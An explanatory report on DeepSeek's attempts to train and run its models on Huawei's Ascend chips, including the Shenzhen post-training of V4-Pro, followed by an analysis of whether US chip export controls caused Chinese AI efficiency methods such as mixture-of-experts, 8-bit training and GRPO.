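DeepSeek has been trying to train models on Huawei's Ascend chips since 2025, so far with less to show for it than Meituan. Much of the story comes from unnamed sources, and part of it is still only a plan:

| Date | Step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Huawei's cloud division runs V3 and R1 on Ascends | Documented |
| Before August 2025 | DeepSeek fails to train its next model on Ascends | Unnamed sources |
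| Before April 2026 | DeepSeek trains V4, mainly on Nvidia chips | Unnamed sources |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek releases V4 with support for Ascends | Documented |
| June and July 2026 | A Shenzhen team post-trains V4 on Ascends | Documented |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek seeks 160,000 Ascends for a new data center | Plan, unnamed sources |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek publishes its low-level software for Ascends | Documented |
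| October 2026 | DeepSeek helps design future Ascends | Unnamed sources |
| 2027 | DeepSeek pre-trains V5 on Ascends | Plan, unnamed sources |

DeepSeek's move to Huawei chips began with inference, which went smoothly. The Chinese financial news agency 财联社 (2026), in *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练*, cites a book on Huawei's Ascend chips by Fang Xingdong of Zhejiang University. According to Fang, Huawei's leaders told its cloud division on January 28, 2025, to support DeepSeek's models quickly. Over the next few days, during the Lunar New Year holiday, the two companies got V3 and R1 running on more than 3,000 Ascend chips.

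### The failed training run of 2025

After R1's release, Chinese authorities encouraged DeepSeek to replace Nvidia's chips with Huawei's Ascends, according to three people who spoke to the Financial Times (Olcott and Wu 2025, *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei’s chips*). DeepSeek tried to train R2, R1's planned successor, on Ascends but kept running into technical problems. Huawei sent engineers to its office, but DeepSeek still could not complete a successful run (The Decoder, *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*). DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for inference. The sources said the technical problems were the main reason R2 missed its planned May launch.

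SemiWiki's *Difficulties training the start-up’s latest model with Huawei’s Ascend chips* lists three weaknesses from the Financial Times report: poor stability, slower links between chips, and worse software than Nvidia's.

Stability matters more in training than in inference. If a chip fails while serving users, the operator can send their questions to another chip, but a failure during training stops the whole run. If the run stops for an hour every four hours, it loses a quarter of its time.

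Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains that chips are left waiting for data when the links between them are slow. DeepSeek had already needed its DualPipe schedule to cope with slow links on the H800.

The software problem was probably worse for DeepSeek than for most developers, because DeepSeek had written part of V3's communication code in PTX, which works only on Nvidia chips. The Ascend chips of 2025 also had no circuits for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so DeepSeek could not have used its 8-bit training method on them.

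These complaints are about Ascends in general, and any of them could have stopped R2. But the chips could train a model of this kind, since Huawei had trained the slightly larger Pangu Ultra MoE on about 6,000 of them by May 2025. Huawei had chosen that model's dimensions to suit the chip, and its own engineers wrote the software. DeepSeek started with a design and code made for Nvidia chips, so its failure is better evidence of how hard it is to switch than of what Ascends can do.

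Liu and Osawa reported in The Information that DeepSeek had decided to train some of its smaller models on Huawei's chips and keep Nvidia's for the largest. Their three sources described this as a response to government pressure. The split also makes technical sense because training a small model takes fewer chips, so a run fails less often and depends less on links between servers.

### The hardware behind V4

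DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on April 24, 2026. It had reportedly spent months adapting the model to Huawei and Cambricon chips, and had given early access to Chinese chipmakers but not to Nvidia. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent ordered hundreds of thousands of Ascend 950PRs to run V4, raising the chip's price by 20%, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek v4 will reportedly run entirely on Huawei chips*. The report concerns running the finished model, not training it.

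DeepSeek's own statements were also about running V4. The company said it had optimized the model for Huawei's Ascend platform. On its developer page, it wrote that a shortage of high-end compute limited how many requests V4-Pro could handle. It expected to cut V4-Pro's price substantially once Huawei shipped Ascend 950 supernodes in volume in the second half of the year.

Most of the evidence suggests that DeepSeek trained its models on Nvidia chips. In February, a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its new model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In September, Bloomberg wrote that DeepSeek had tried to train earlier models on Huawei's chips but still relied on Nvidia's for training, according to Сизов's (2026) Ukrainian translation, *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei*.

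However, Reuters also reported that DeepSeek had used Ascends for some of V4's training. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* points out that "training" can mean pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or even generating artificial training text, and that Huawei did not say which it meant. The reports are compatible if DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Nvidia chips and did some later work on Ascends. That seems most likely, but no public document confirms it.

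Tech Buzz China also quotes a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors about an allocation of roughly 16,000 Huawei chips. Liang reportedly considered them equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series. This four-to-one ratio fits the Ascend 950 better than the 910C. A B200 is about 4.5 times as fast as a 950 in 16-bit arithmetic, while 16,000 910Cs would equal about 5,500 B200s.

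### Post-training V4 in Shenzhen

In June 2026, a team from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, Huawei and other institutions announced that it had post-trained V4-Pro on a cluster of Ascend 910Cs. James (2026) reports in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* that the Shenzhen government said the cluster had 1,000 chips. DeepSeek had published the model's parameters, so the team could do this without DeepSeek's involvement.

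The technical report, *SLAI T-Rex*, describes full-parameter training, in which the team adjusted all 1.6 trillion of V4's parameters. Many developers save memory by fine-tuning only a small part of a large model. The team wanted to improve V4 at operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling nurses or routing trucks. The model has to turn a description of such a problem into equations and write a program that solves them.

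Training had two stages. In continued pre-training, the model learned to predict the next token in documents about operations research, mixed with general text, math and code. In supervised fine-tuning, it learned from about 10,000 worked examples, many of which the team generated with V4-Flash and checked by running the programs.

With the standard open-source setup, V4-Pro trained at an MFU of only 11.67%. The team traced the low speed to several causes:

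- Communication took 52% of the chips' working time. Most of it came from adding up results across chips and passing data between pipeline stages. Sending tokens to experts took only 8% of the total, because the supernode's links are fast.
- Only a third of the calculation time went to matrix multiplication. Much of the rest went to tens of thousands of short operators that copied numbers or converted them between formats.
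- Sparse attention kept fetching the same data. Neighboring tokens choose almost identical sets of earlier tokens, but the software loaded them again for each one.

The engineers first split the attention matrices over two chips instead of four, which reduced communication. They also kept the optimizer's data in the servers' main memory and loaded it in pieces, so the chips could update one piece while the next was arriving.

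They rejected a version of DualPipe, a schedule that DeepSeek had designed for the H800's slow links. It was a poor fit for Huawei's supernode because it keeps extra parameters on each chip, and training already used up to 55 of the 64 GB available. It would also have hidden mainly the traffic to the experts, which was not the problem here.

To speed up the calculations, the engineers combined chains of short operators. One such chain capped the values inside V4's experts, which DeepSeek did to keep training stable. This step took six operators on the Ascends, and combining them into one made it 8.9 times as fast in the forward pass. The team also built an AI agent, AuraKernel, that rewrites operators, tests them on the chip and keeps the improvements. AuraKernel made the backward pass of sparse attention about 1.2 times as fast, partly by processing several neighboring tokens together.

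Together, these changes raised the MFU to 34.22% and the speed to almost three times the original. That MFU is close to V3's 35%, but attention may have been counted differently in the two figures.

The models improved too. The table gives average scores on four operations research tests, with four attempts per problem:

| Model | Original | After fine-tuning only | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
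| V4-Flash | 70.1 | 72.2 | 78.9 |
| V4-Pro | 70.2 | 76.7 | 77.3 |

V4-Flash's score with one attempt per problem rose from 60.5 to 71.8, overtaking OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini, which scored 67.8. Its general abilities hardly changed. These gains show that the chips computed the updates well enough for the models to learn. The size of the gains depends mostly on the training data. When the team used 50,000 generated examples instead of 10,000, V4-Flash got slightly worse on two of the four tests and barely changed on the others.

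### Why post-training is an easier test

Post-training V4-Pro requires the same kinds of calculation as pre-training it, and as much memory for the parameters. The Shenzhen project was therefore a serious test of whether Ascend chips can train such a model, but a much weaker test of whether they can sustain a long training run.

In the team's main stability test, V4-Flash trained for 800 steps without a skipped step or an invalid number. Each step used 128 texts of up to 8,192 tokens, so the whole run covered at most 839 million tokens. DeepSeek had pre-trained the same model on 32 trillion tokens, about 38,000 times as many. A rare chip fault or a small rounding error may have no effect on a test this short but can still ruin a full pre-training run.

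The stability test also used a small cluster of 128 "910C" chips, with 64 GB each and 16 to a server. The team was probably counting each of the 910C's two dies as a chip, as Meituan seems to have done. If the 1,000 chips in the June announcement are also dies, they make up 500 complete 910Cs.

At an MFU of 34%, a die with a peak of 390 trillion operations per second does about 133 trillion useful ones. V4-Pro's pre-training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so repeating it on 1,000 dies would take 2.3 years. Finishing in two months would require about 14,000 dies. A cluster that size would fail far more often and have to send more data between supernodes.

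Post-training also starts from a model that already works. If its scores suddenly fall, engineers know something went wrong and can easily return to the original. During pre-training, they have no finished version of the model for comparison. The Shenzhen team left reinforcement learning for future work, so the project tested only part of post-training.

### 160,000 chips for Inner Mongolia

Liang told investors that training on more Chinese chips was a major priority. He expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to two people cited in The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*.

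In early September, Bloomberg reported a much larger plan, in which DeepSeek would install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data center it was building in Inner Mongolia. Their combined peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic would match that of about 81,000 H200s and be 40 times that of the cluster that trained V3. The chips would cost $3.2 billion at Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 each. They would be only part of the site, which has a planned capacity of around a gigawatt, according to Outlook Business' *DeepSeek bets on 160,000 Huawei chips to power AI push*.

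DeepSeek intended to use the chips to run its models. Although Huawei designed the 950DT for training, one of Bloomberg's sources said DeepSeek had no current plans to train on the chips. The size of the cluster is therefore not evidence that DeepSeek is moving to training on Ascends.

Huawei may also need more than a year to deliver the order. According to the same report, a shortage of components such as high-end memory limits its 2026 output of the 950DT to hundreds of thousands of chips. Epoch AI's forecast implies about 320,000. DeepSeek's order would take half of that, and Huawei has other customers to supply.

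### TileLang and a say in future chips

On September 30, DeepSeek published Ascend versions of much of its low-level software. The release includes DeepGEMM for matrix multiplication, FlashMLA for attention and DeepEP for sending tokens to experts. Huawei contributed a network design for its supernodes and gave DeepSeek's engineers access to the chip's low-level instructions.

Much of this work relies on TileLang, a programming language for writing operators. Engineers describe how to divide matrices into blocks, called tiles, and what to calculate with each block. A compiler then turns the description into code for a particular chip. This saves DeepSeek from writing every operator in both Nvidia's CUDA and Huawei's AscendC, though engineers still have to tune important operators for each chip. TileLang addresses one of the weaknesses reported in 2025 by letting DeepSeek move more of its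 own code to Ascends instead of depending on what Huawei supplies.

*The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes the relationship as a trade, since DeepSeek cannot buy all the compute it needs and Huawei needs a leading developer to show that its chips can train and run the best models. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2028, or even 2027, and call Huawei's software ecosystem "already mature." The Shenzhen results suggest that that description is too generous, at least for training on the 910C, because the standard setup used so little of the chip's speed.

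Shan and Patel also found many versions of the 950, with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory. Huawei pairs weaker dies with weaker memory because only some of its parts meet the full specification. This lets it sell more of what it makes, but mixing versions would slow a training run.

DeepSeek is also helping to shape Huawei's future chips, according to two people cited in The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips*. They described the collaboration as closer than is usual between a chipmaker and its customer. DeepSeek's requests to Huawei are not public, but its engineers have published hardware proposals before, including one for a separate communication processor after training V3. Chips take years to design, so any changes DeepSeek requested would probably come too late for the 950.

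### The plan for V5

On November 3, Cailian Press (财联社), citing several people in the supply chain, reported that DeepSeek planned to pre-train its next large model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, says the chip is the Ascend 950 and training could take place in 2027. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes the news to STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper. These articles all seem to rely on the same reporting, so they should not count as independent confirmation.

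The report fits what Liang told investors, but not what Bloomberg's source said about the 950DTs two months earlier. DeepSeek may have changed its plans, or it may want to train V5 on different chips from those in Inner Mongolia. One of the sources may also have been wrong.

Meituan had already completed pre-training on Chinese chips with LongCat-2.0, a model as large as V4-Pro, although according to Cailian Press (财联社), V5 would be the first test of whether a top Chinese model can do this. Success with V5 would still be important, because DeepSeek has more to lose from a weaker model than Meituan does.

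The 950 should suit DeepSeek better than the chips it tried in 2025, because it supports 8-bit training. It is less clear whether DeepSeek can get enough of them. If pre-training compute triples again, as it did from V3 to V4-Pro, V5 will need about 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At an MFU of 17%, the estimate for LongCat-2.0, the 16,000 Huawei chips that Liang mentioned would take more than eight months to train V5 if they are 950s. The 160,000 chips planned for Inner Mongolia would take 25 days. Training in 8 bits could shorten both times, but any chips training V5 cannot serve V4-Pro, which is already short of compute.

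## Did scarcity cause the efficiency gains?

Many observers credit the export controls with making Chinese developers efficient. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (January 2025) argues that the controls might be speeding up China's progress in AI. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025), by Hugging Face, which runs the main platform for sharing AI models, argues that chip scarcity "likely incentivized" many of the methods Chinese developers have published.

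The evidence that scarcity caused the efficiency gains is good for a few methods that work around the weaknesses of particular chips, but weak for mixture-of-experts and 8-bit training. Those two techniques probably saved more compute, but they came from Western researchers who faced no export controls.

### Four tests

Nobody disputes that Chinese developers were short of chips and worked hard on efficiency. The causal claim goes further: without the controls, these methods would have come later, worked less well or come from developers elsewhere. Testing this directly would take a second DeepSeek that could buy all the H100s it wanted. Four indirect tests are possible:

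- Timing: if researchers published a method before October 2022, the controls did not cause its invention.
- Fit: a response to the controls should relieve something the controls restricted.
- Comparison: if developers with plenty of chips did the same thing, scarcity was not necessary.
- Testimony: engineers sometimes explain why they chose a method.

High-Flyer founded DeepSeek in 2023, so everything DeepSeek has published came after the first export rule. That timing is consistent with the controls having caused its efficiency gains, but doesn't prove it. Almost any saving helps a company that can't get enough chips, but it also helps one that just wants to spend less, so a method is evidence of the controls' influence only if it addresses a limit they imposed. The H800 had slower links between chips than the H100, but the same memory and the same speed in the arithmetic that language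 models use. A method that compensates for slow links therefore suggests that the controls influenced it, while a method that saves memory does not.

| Method | Earlier work | Relieves what the controls restricted? | Used by developers with ample chips? | Developers' stated reason | Likely effect of the controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts | Google, 2017 to 2021 | Only the overall shortage | Yes, before and after V3 | Cheaper training | Faster adoption at most |
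| 8-bit training | Nvidia, Arm and Intel, 2022 | Only the overall shortage | Yes, before and after V3 | Saving time and memory | Faster adoption at most |
| Latent attention (MLA) | Google, 2019 and 2023 (other ways to shrink the cache) | Not on the H800 | Similar methods | A researcher's own idea | Little |
| GRPO (reinforcement learning) | OpenAI, 2017 (the method it simplifies) | Only the overall shortage | Yes, after DeepSeek published it | Saving memory | Unclear |
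| Training without tensor parallelism | Several developers | Yes, slow NVLink | Less need for it | Slow NVLink | Strong |
| Four-server limit and DualPipe | ETH Zurich, 2021 (pipelines fed from both ends) | Partly | Similar methods | Heavy traffic between servers | Moderate |
| Sparse attention | OpenAI, 2019 | Only the overall shortage | Simpler versions | Cheaper long texts | Unclear |
| Ling's training on mixed chips | Google, 2023 (groups of chips that rarely synchronize) | Yes, scarce H100s and H800s | Little reason to | Scarce H100s and H800s | Strong |

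### Mixture-of-experts and 8-bit training

Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google trained language models with sparse expert layers in 2017, the largest with 137 billion parameters. In January 2021, Google introduced the Switch Transformer, which had up to 1.6 trillion parameters and sent each token to only one expert per layer. In one test, a Switch Transformer reached the same quality as a comparable dense model in one-seventh of the time. Google designs its own AI chips and had as much compute as almost any company in the world, but it still had reason to make its models sparse because it wanted better models for the same compute.

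Other Western developers followed before V3 came out. The French start-up Mistral released a mixture-of-experts model in December 2023, and the American companies Databricks and xAI did so in March 2024. In 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick used 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters on each token, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used 5.1 billion of 117 billion. Both used a little over 4%, compared with 5.5% for V3. Meta and OpenAI chose sparse models even though they had far more chips than DeepSeek, but they may have learned from DeepSeek by then.

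Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is some evidence for the scarcity argument. Meta knew about mixture-of-experts models in 2024 but chose a dense model to keep training stable, and DeepSeek's V3 later beat it with about a tenth of the compute per token. Using that much compute was easier for Meta with 16,000 H100s than it would have been for DeepSeek with 2,048 H800s. The controls may therefore have pushed Chinese developers to adopt mixture-of-experts models sooner. But Mistral, which could buy any chip it had the money for, adopted them a year before V3, so a limited budget would also explain DeepSeek's choice.

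Tencent's Hunyuan-Large doesn't fit the scarcity argument well. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), which uses clues in published code to identify the chips behind a model, concludes that Tencent trained it on H20s. An H20 does arithmetic far more slowly than the H800s used for V3, so if slow arithmetic drives developers toward sparse models, Hunyuan-Large should be sparser than V3. It is less sparse, using 52 billion of its 389 billion parameters (13%) on each token. This is only one pair of models, though, and Tencent may have been more cautious than DeepSeek.

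The history of 8-bit training is similar. Nvidia announced the H100, its first data center chip with circuits for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, in March 2022, seven months before the controls. That September, researchers at Nvidia, Arm and Intel reported tests of 8-bit training on language models with up to 175 billion parameters. In 2023, Microsoft researchers extended the method to more of the data that chips store and exchange during training. The same year, the American start-up Inflection AI trained a closed model, Inflection-2, on 5,000 H100s using a mix of 8-bit and higher precision. The run used about 10²⁵ FLOP, three times as much as V3's pre-training.

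The H800 kept the H100's full 8-bit speed, so DeepSeek's 8-bit training did not make up for anything Nvidia had removed. The controls made 8-bit training harder for some developers, because the A100 and the Ascend 910B have no circuits for it. DeepSeek improved the method with finer scaling factors and more precise sums. But the H100 had the same problem with imprecise sums, so an American developer had the same reason to fix it.

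### Latent attention and GRPO

Hugging Face cites two DeepSeek methods in particular. One is multi-head latent attention (MLA), which reduces the memory a model needs while generating text. DeepSeek probably didn't design MLA around the controls, because the H800 had as much memory as the H100, and the H20 had more. MLA also requires extra arithmetic during generation, and the H20 has limited computing power.

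In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese media company 36Kr, translated by the newsletter ChinaTalk, DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said MLA began when a young researcher summarized how attention mechanisms had developed and decided to design an alternative. Liang did not mention chips in this account. Western developers had also worked on the problem that MLA addresses. In 2019, Google researchers proposed letting attention heads share keys and values, and Meta later used a version of this in Llama 2.

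The other method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek published in early 2024. PPO, the common method at the time, trains a second model to estimate how well an attempt should turn out. GRPO instead has the model make several attempts at the same problem and compares each score with the group's average, which saves the memory and compute that the second model would need.

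GRPO is better evidence than MLA that Chinese developers found something others lacked. Hugging Face quotes Jerry Tworek, then a research lead at OpenAI, as saying that it had "in a large way accelerated" reinforcement learning research at most US labs. Without DeepSeek, those labs might have found it later. This shows that DeepSeek's researchers were good, but they might also have found GRPO with more chips, because dropping a whole model from the training setup is attractive on any budget.

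### Slow links and unfamiliar chips

Part of V3's communication design is more closely connected to the controls. DeepSeek trained V3 without tensor parallelism because the H800's NVLink is slow. With H100s, DeepSeek would have had less reason to avoid tensor parallelism.

The limit of four servers per token and the DualPipe schedule mostly deal with traffic between servers, which runs over InfiniBand. InfiniBand was just as fast in China as in the United States, so a developer that spread V3's experts over eight servers of H100s would have faced the same bottleneck. The H800 made the bottleneck worse indirectly, because DeepSeek had to rely more on pipelines and on spreading experts across servers after giving up tensor parallelism. The controls probably explain some, but not all, of the effort DeepSeek put into these techniques.

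The link between scarcity and efficiency is clearest for methods that let developers use chips they would not otherwise have chosen. Ant wrote that it trained Ling on five kinds of accelerator because H100s and H800s were scarce. Huawei spread Pangu's experts to suit the slow connections between its servers, and Meituan changed DeepSeek's sparse attention because the chips it used fetched scattered data slowly. American developers with enough Nvidia chips had no reason to make these changes.

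These adaptations are also of little use to developers who use other chips. Meituan's rule that half of the selected tokens must be neighbors saves time mainly because of how its chips read memory, and China Telecom's fix for Huawei's power-saving settings is useful only to Ascend customers. The adaptations helped Chinese developers recover speed that they would have had with better chips and software. The methods that developers around the world have adopted, such as sparse experts and GRPO, are much less connected to the controls.

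### What Liang said about scarcity

The most quoted evidence for the scarcity argument comes from Liang's 2024 interview. When asked about fundraising, he said money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." When asked why DeepSeek worked on new architectures instead of copying Meta's Llama, he said the company needed stronger models "with limited resources."

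The first remark shows that DeepSeek felt the shortage, but Liang was not explaining where its methods came from. The second comes closer to explaining that, though "resources" could include money and people. In the same interview, Liang said that anyone on the team could use the training cluster at any time without approval. A company desperately short of chips would probably have rationed them, at least for experiments.

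Liang made a more direct statement in May 2026, if a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors is genuine. The Low Down, a newsletter by Momentum Works, published a partial translation. Asked about DeepSeek's advantages over American companies, Liang said the Americans had not developed the ability to keep costs low "because they don't have to do it." His explanation is almost exactly the theory of induced innovation, the idea that people invent ways to save whatever is scarce or expensive.

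Liang has not confirmed the transcript. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that Bloomberg had not verified it either, but that DeepSeek suspended a funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by the online reports about the meeting. That suggests at least some of the remarks are real. But Liang was trying to persuade investors that DeepSeek had a lasting advantage, and he did not say whether a lack of chips or money had created it.

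According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang also told the investors that larger internet companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips." If he was right, DeepSeek, the Chinese developer best known for efficiency, may have been less short of Nvidia chips than some of its competitors.

### Evidence from papers and patents

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for a broader effect of the controls. They searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers for terms related to six topics, including efficient training, compression, memory use and running models on small devices. After the October 2022 controls, the number of Chinese papers on these topics rose relative to the number of American ones.

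They calculated the change as follows, with counts for each topic and quarter:

change = (China − US) − (China − US in the third quarter of 2022)

The formula uses the number of efficiency papers, or more exactly the number of authors on them, not their share of each country's research. Suppose both countries start with 100 efficiency papers out of 1,000 AI papers. If China later publishes 200 out of 2,000 and the United States 150 out of 1,500, the measure rises by 50, although both still devote 10% of their papers to efficiency. Something like this may have happened, because Jin and colleagues also show that China's total output of AI papers grew much faster than America's.

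The data on these topics start in 2022, so they cover only three quarters before the controls, too few to tell whether Chinese efficiency research was already growing faster. Many of the search terms also have little to do with training frontier models. A paper on running a small network on a microcontroller counts as much as one on 8-bit training. Jin and colleagues describe their results as an association, which is all the data can support.

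The strongest causal evidence comes from a rule older than the chip controls. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) studies the 2007 "China Rule", with which BIS restricted exports of civilian goods that could help China's military. BIS first listed 77 product categories, then dropped 18 after a review. The dropped categories provide a comparison group, which the AI chip controls lack. The paper compares Chinese companies that had imported the restricted products with companies that had imported only the dropped ones, before and after 2007.

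Companies that lost access to the restricted products bought 89.5% less of them from the United States, and other foreign suppliers did not make up the difference. These companies then raised spending on research and development by 49.1% compared with a comparison group, and their patent applications rose by 41.3%. The increase covered technologies both related and unrelated to the restricted products. Chinese suppliers that made the restricted products more than quadrupled their patent applications in the related technologies.

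This makes it plausible that the chip controls also stimulated research. But BIS chose which 18 categories to drop based on how useful each product was to the military, how much of it American companies exported and whether other countries sold it, not at random. Liu and colleagues reduce the resulting bias by also matching comparable companies, and get similar results. Patents are also an imperfect measure of research, since a company can file many that are worth little.

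The study's most dramatic result is about suppliers, whose closest equivalent today is Huawei, so it fits the rapid development of Huawei's Ascend chips better than it fits DeepSeek's methods. Learning to train with fewer chips is a different response from learning to make the missing chips, and the patent figures don't separate inventions that use less of an input from other inventions.

Later sanctions don't give a clear answer either. Economists studying Chinese companies on the US Entity List, a trade blacklist, disagree about whether a listing raises or lowers patenting. The AI boom makes the period since 2022 especially hard to interpret. *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that companies affected by the October 2022 controls increased research spending and patent filings more than a comparable group. It suggests that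 the affected companies were simply better placed to profit from demand for AI chips. Demand for AI may have driven Chinese efficiency research too.

### Whether DeepSeek beat the trend

If scarcity made Chinese developers unusually inventive, their models should be cheaper than the general trend predicts. Amodei, who estimates that the cost of a given result falls fourfold a year, argued in January 2025 that V3 was no cheaper than this trend predicted. He calls any improvement that gives the same result for less compute a "compute multiplier." With a multiplier of 2, a model that would have cost $10 million costs $5 million. He wrote that every leading company regularly finds small multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes finds medium ones of about 2, and very occasionally finds large ones of about 10. Two medium multipliers a year are enough to produce the fourfold fall.

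In the rest of the calculation, quoted by Data Center Dynamics, Amodei noted that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier, so the trend alone would make a comparable model three to four times cheaper. He also considered V3 worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o by about a factor of two in compute. A model that was "totally 'on trend'" could therefore cost about eight times less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Eight times V3's $5.6 million is about $45 million, which is consistent with the few tens of millions that Amodei gives for Claude.

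Amodei competes with DeepSeek and wanted stricter controls, but independent research also shows that efficiency was improving quickly long before the controls began. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed accuracy fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. Moore's law would have made hardware only 11 times more efficient over the same period. For language models, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate by Epoch AI researchers that efficiency improved by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times per year.

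At this slower rate, nine to twelve months of progress would have made V3 two to two and a half times cheaper, or four to five times cheaper with Amodei's allowance for quality. The American model would then have cost $22 million to $28 million, which is still in line with Amodei's figure of a few tens of millions for Claude. V3's cost therefore looks fairly normal at either rate, although Amodei's figure is vague enough to fit a wide range of costs.

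One reply is that V3 was on trend only because scarcity forced DeepSeek to catch up. In the July 2024 interview, Liang estimated that the best Chinese developers needed twice as much compute as the world's best because their architectures and training methods were weaker, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently. This fourfold gap equals about one year of progress if efficiency improves fourfold per year. If V3 was on trend five months later, DeepSeek had improved faster than the leaders.

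Scarcity may have caused the efficiency gains, but that fits poorly with Liang's estimate. Almost two years after the first controls, he still thought Chinese developers were less efficient than Americans with better chips. DeepSeek may also have caught up quickly because its researchers already knew from others' published work which approaches succeed.

Chinese and American developers are hard to compare because DeepSeek publishes its methods and most American companies don't, a problem Hugging Face acknowledges. Chinese developers may look more inventive partly because outsiders can read about their methods. Amodei wrote that US companies would adopt DeepSeek's innovations to the extent they had not already discovered them, which leaves open how many they had.

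### Money, prices and other people's models

Limited capital gave Chinese developers another reason to economize. Chan (2026), a China specialist at Brookings, told a House committee that efficiency was central to Chinese companies' research "largely out of necessity," citing both the export controls and limited capital. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. The two causes are hard to separate because a company that can't buy the best chips also has less to spend its money on.

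Liang's statement that money was not the problem is evidence that the chip shortage led to DeepSeek's efficiency gains in 2024. But in the leaked transcript he said that DeepSeek could not afford as much high-quality human labeling of training data as its American competitors, and chip controls do not directly affect the cost of labeling.

Price competition gave developers a reason to cut inference costs. In May 2024, DeepSeek released V2 and charged 1 yuan per million tokens, about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Zhipu cut the price of an entry-level model five days later, and ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent also lowered their prices. Liang said that DeepSeek had set its price slightly above its costs, which MLA and sparse experts had reduced. Cheaper inference would have given a company the same advantage if H100s had been plentiful.

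Existing engineering habits probably contributed to the efficiency gains too. High-Flyer had built its cheap A100 cluster before any US rule restricted those chips. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* describes the fund as unusually focused on data center engineering, in a business where nanoseconds can matter. By mid-2022, High-Flyer had spent more than 1.2 billion yuan on two data centers. DeepSeek inherited engineers who already knew how to get more out of hardware.

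Some apparent efficiency may also come from other companies' compute. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all reported large distillation campaigns, and Anthropic attributed some to DeepSeek and other Chinese companies. Chan considers these campaigns serious but says they can't fully explain Chinese models' progress, because distillation improves a model only to a limited extent and Chinese developers have published real innovations. The more a model depends on distillation, the more its training cost understates the compute behind it.

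### Why efficiency does not replace compute

Even if scarcity did produce some of these methods, they don't cancel out the shortage, because developers with more chips can use them too. Suppose one company has 10,000 chips and another has 100,000, and a new method halves the compute needed for a given model. The first company can now do what used to take 20,000 chips and the second can do what used to take 200,000, so the second still has ten times as much compute.

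Companies usually put the savings from efficiency gains into better models. Amodei wrote that these gains cause companies to "spend more, not less" on training because a more capable model is so valuable. DeepSeek, for example, used about three times as much compute to pre-train V4-Pro as it had for V3. Allen told Congress that he saw some merit in the view that the controls had failed to restrain China's AI companies, but he rejected the conclusion that leading models no longer need huge numbers of advanced chips.

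Some methods even help large developers more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested important innovations from 2012 to 2023 by removing them from small models one at a time. Together they accounted for less than a factor of 10 of the estimated 22,000-fold efficiency gain. Other innovations described in the literature added less than another factor of 10. Most of the remaining gain came from methods whose advantage grows with compute, mainly the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, the basis of today's language models. If a method doubles the value of 10,000 chips but triples the value of 100,000, the gap between the two companies in the example grows from 10 times to 15 times.

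Because DeepSeek publishes its methods, American developers can read how it balances work among its models' experts or trains in 8 bits, and then apply those methods on larger clusters. Chinese developers learn much less about how the best closed American models work. Liang argued in 2024 that secrecy offers only temporary protection and that DeepSeek's real advantage was a team that kept learning.

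The shortage may also have slowed the search for better methods. In the leaked transcript, Liang said that exploratory research needed ideas more than chips. That may be true at first, but the tests that DeepSeek published for V3 took almost a fifth as much compute as pre-training the model. If a method's advantage appears only at large scale, a company without enough chips for large tests may wrongly reject it. The controls gave Chinese developers a stronger reason to look for efficient methods but fewer chips to test them on, and nobody has measured which effect was larger. Liang apparently did not think efficiency had solved the problem, because he told investors that a lack of compute kept China's best developers from catching up with the Americans, according to Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026).

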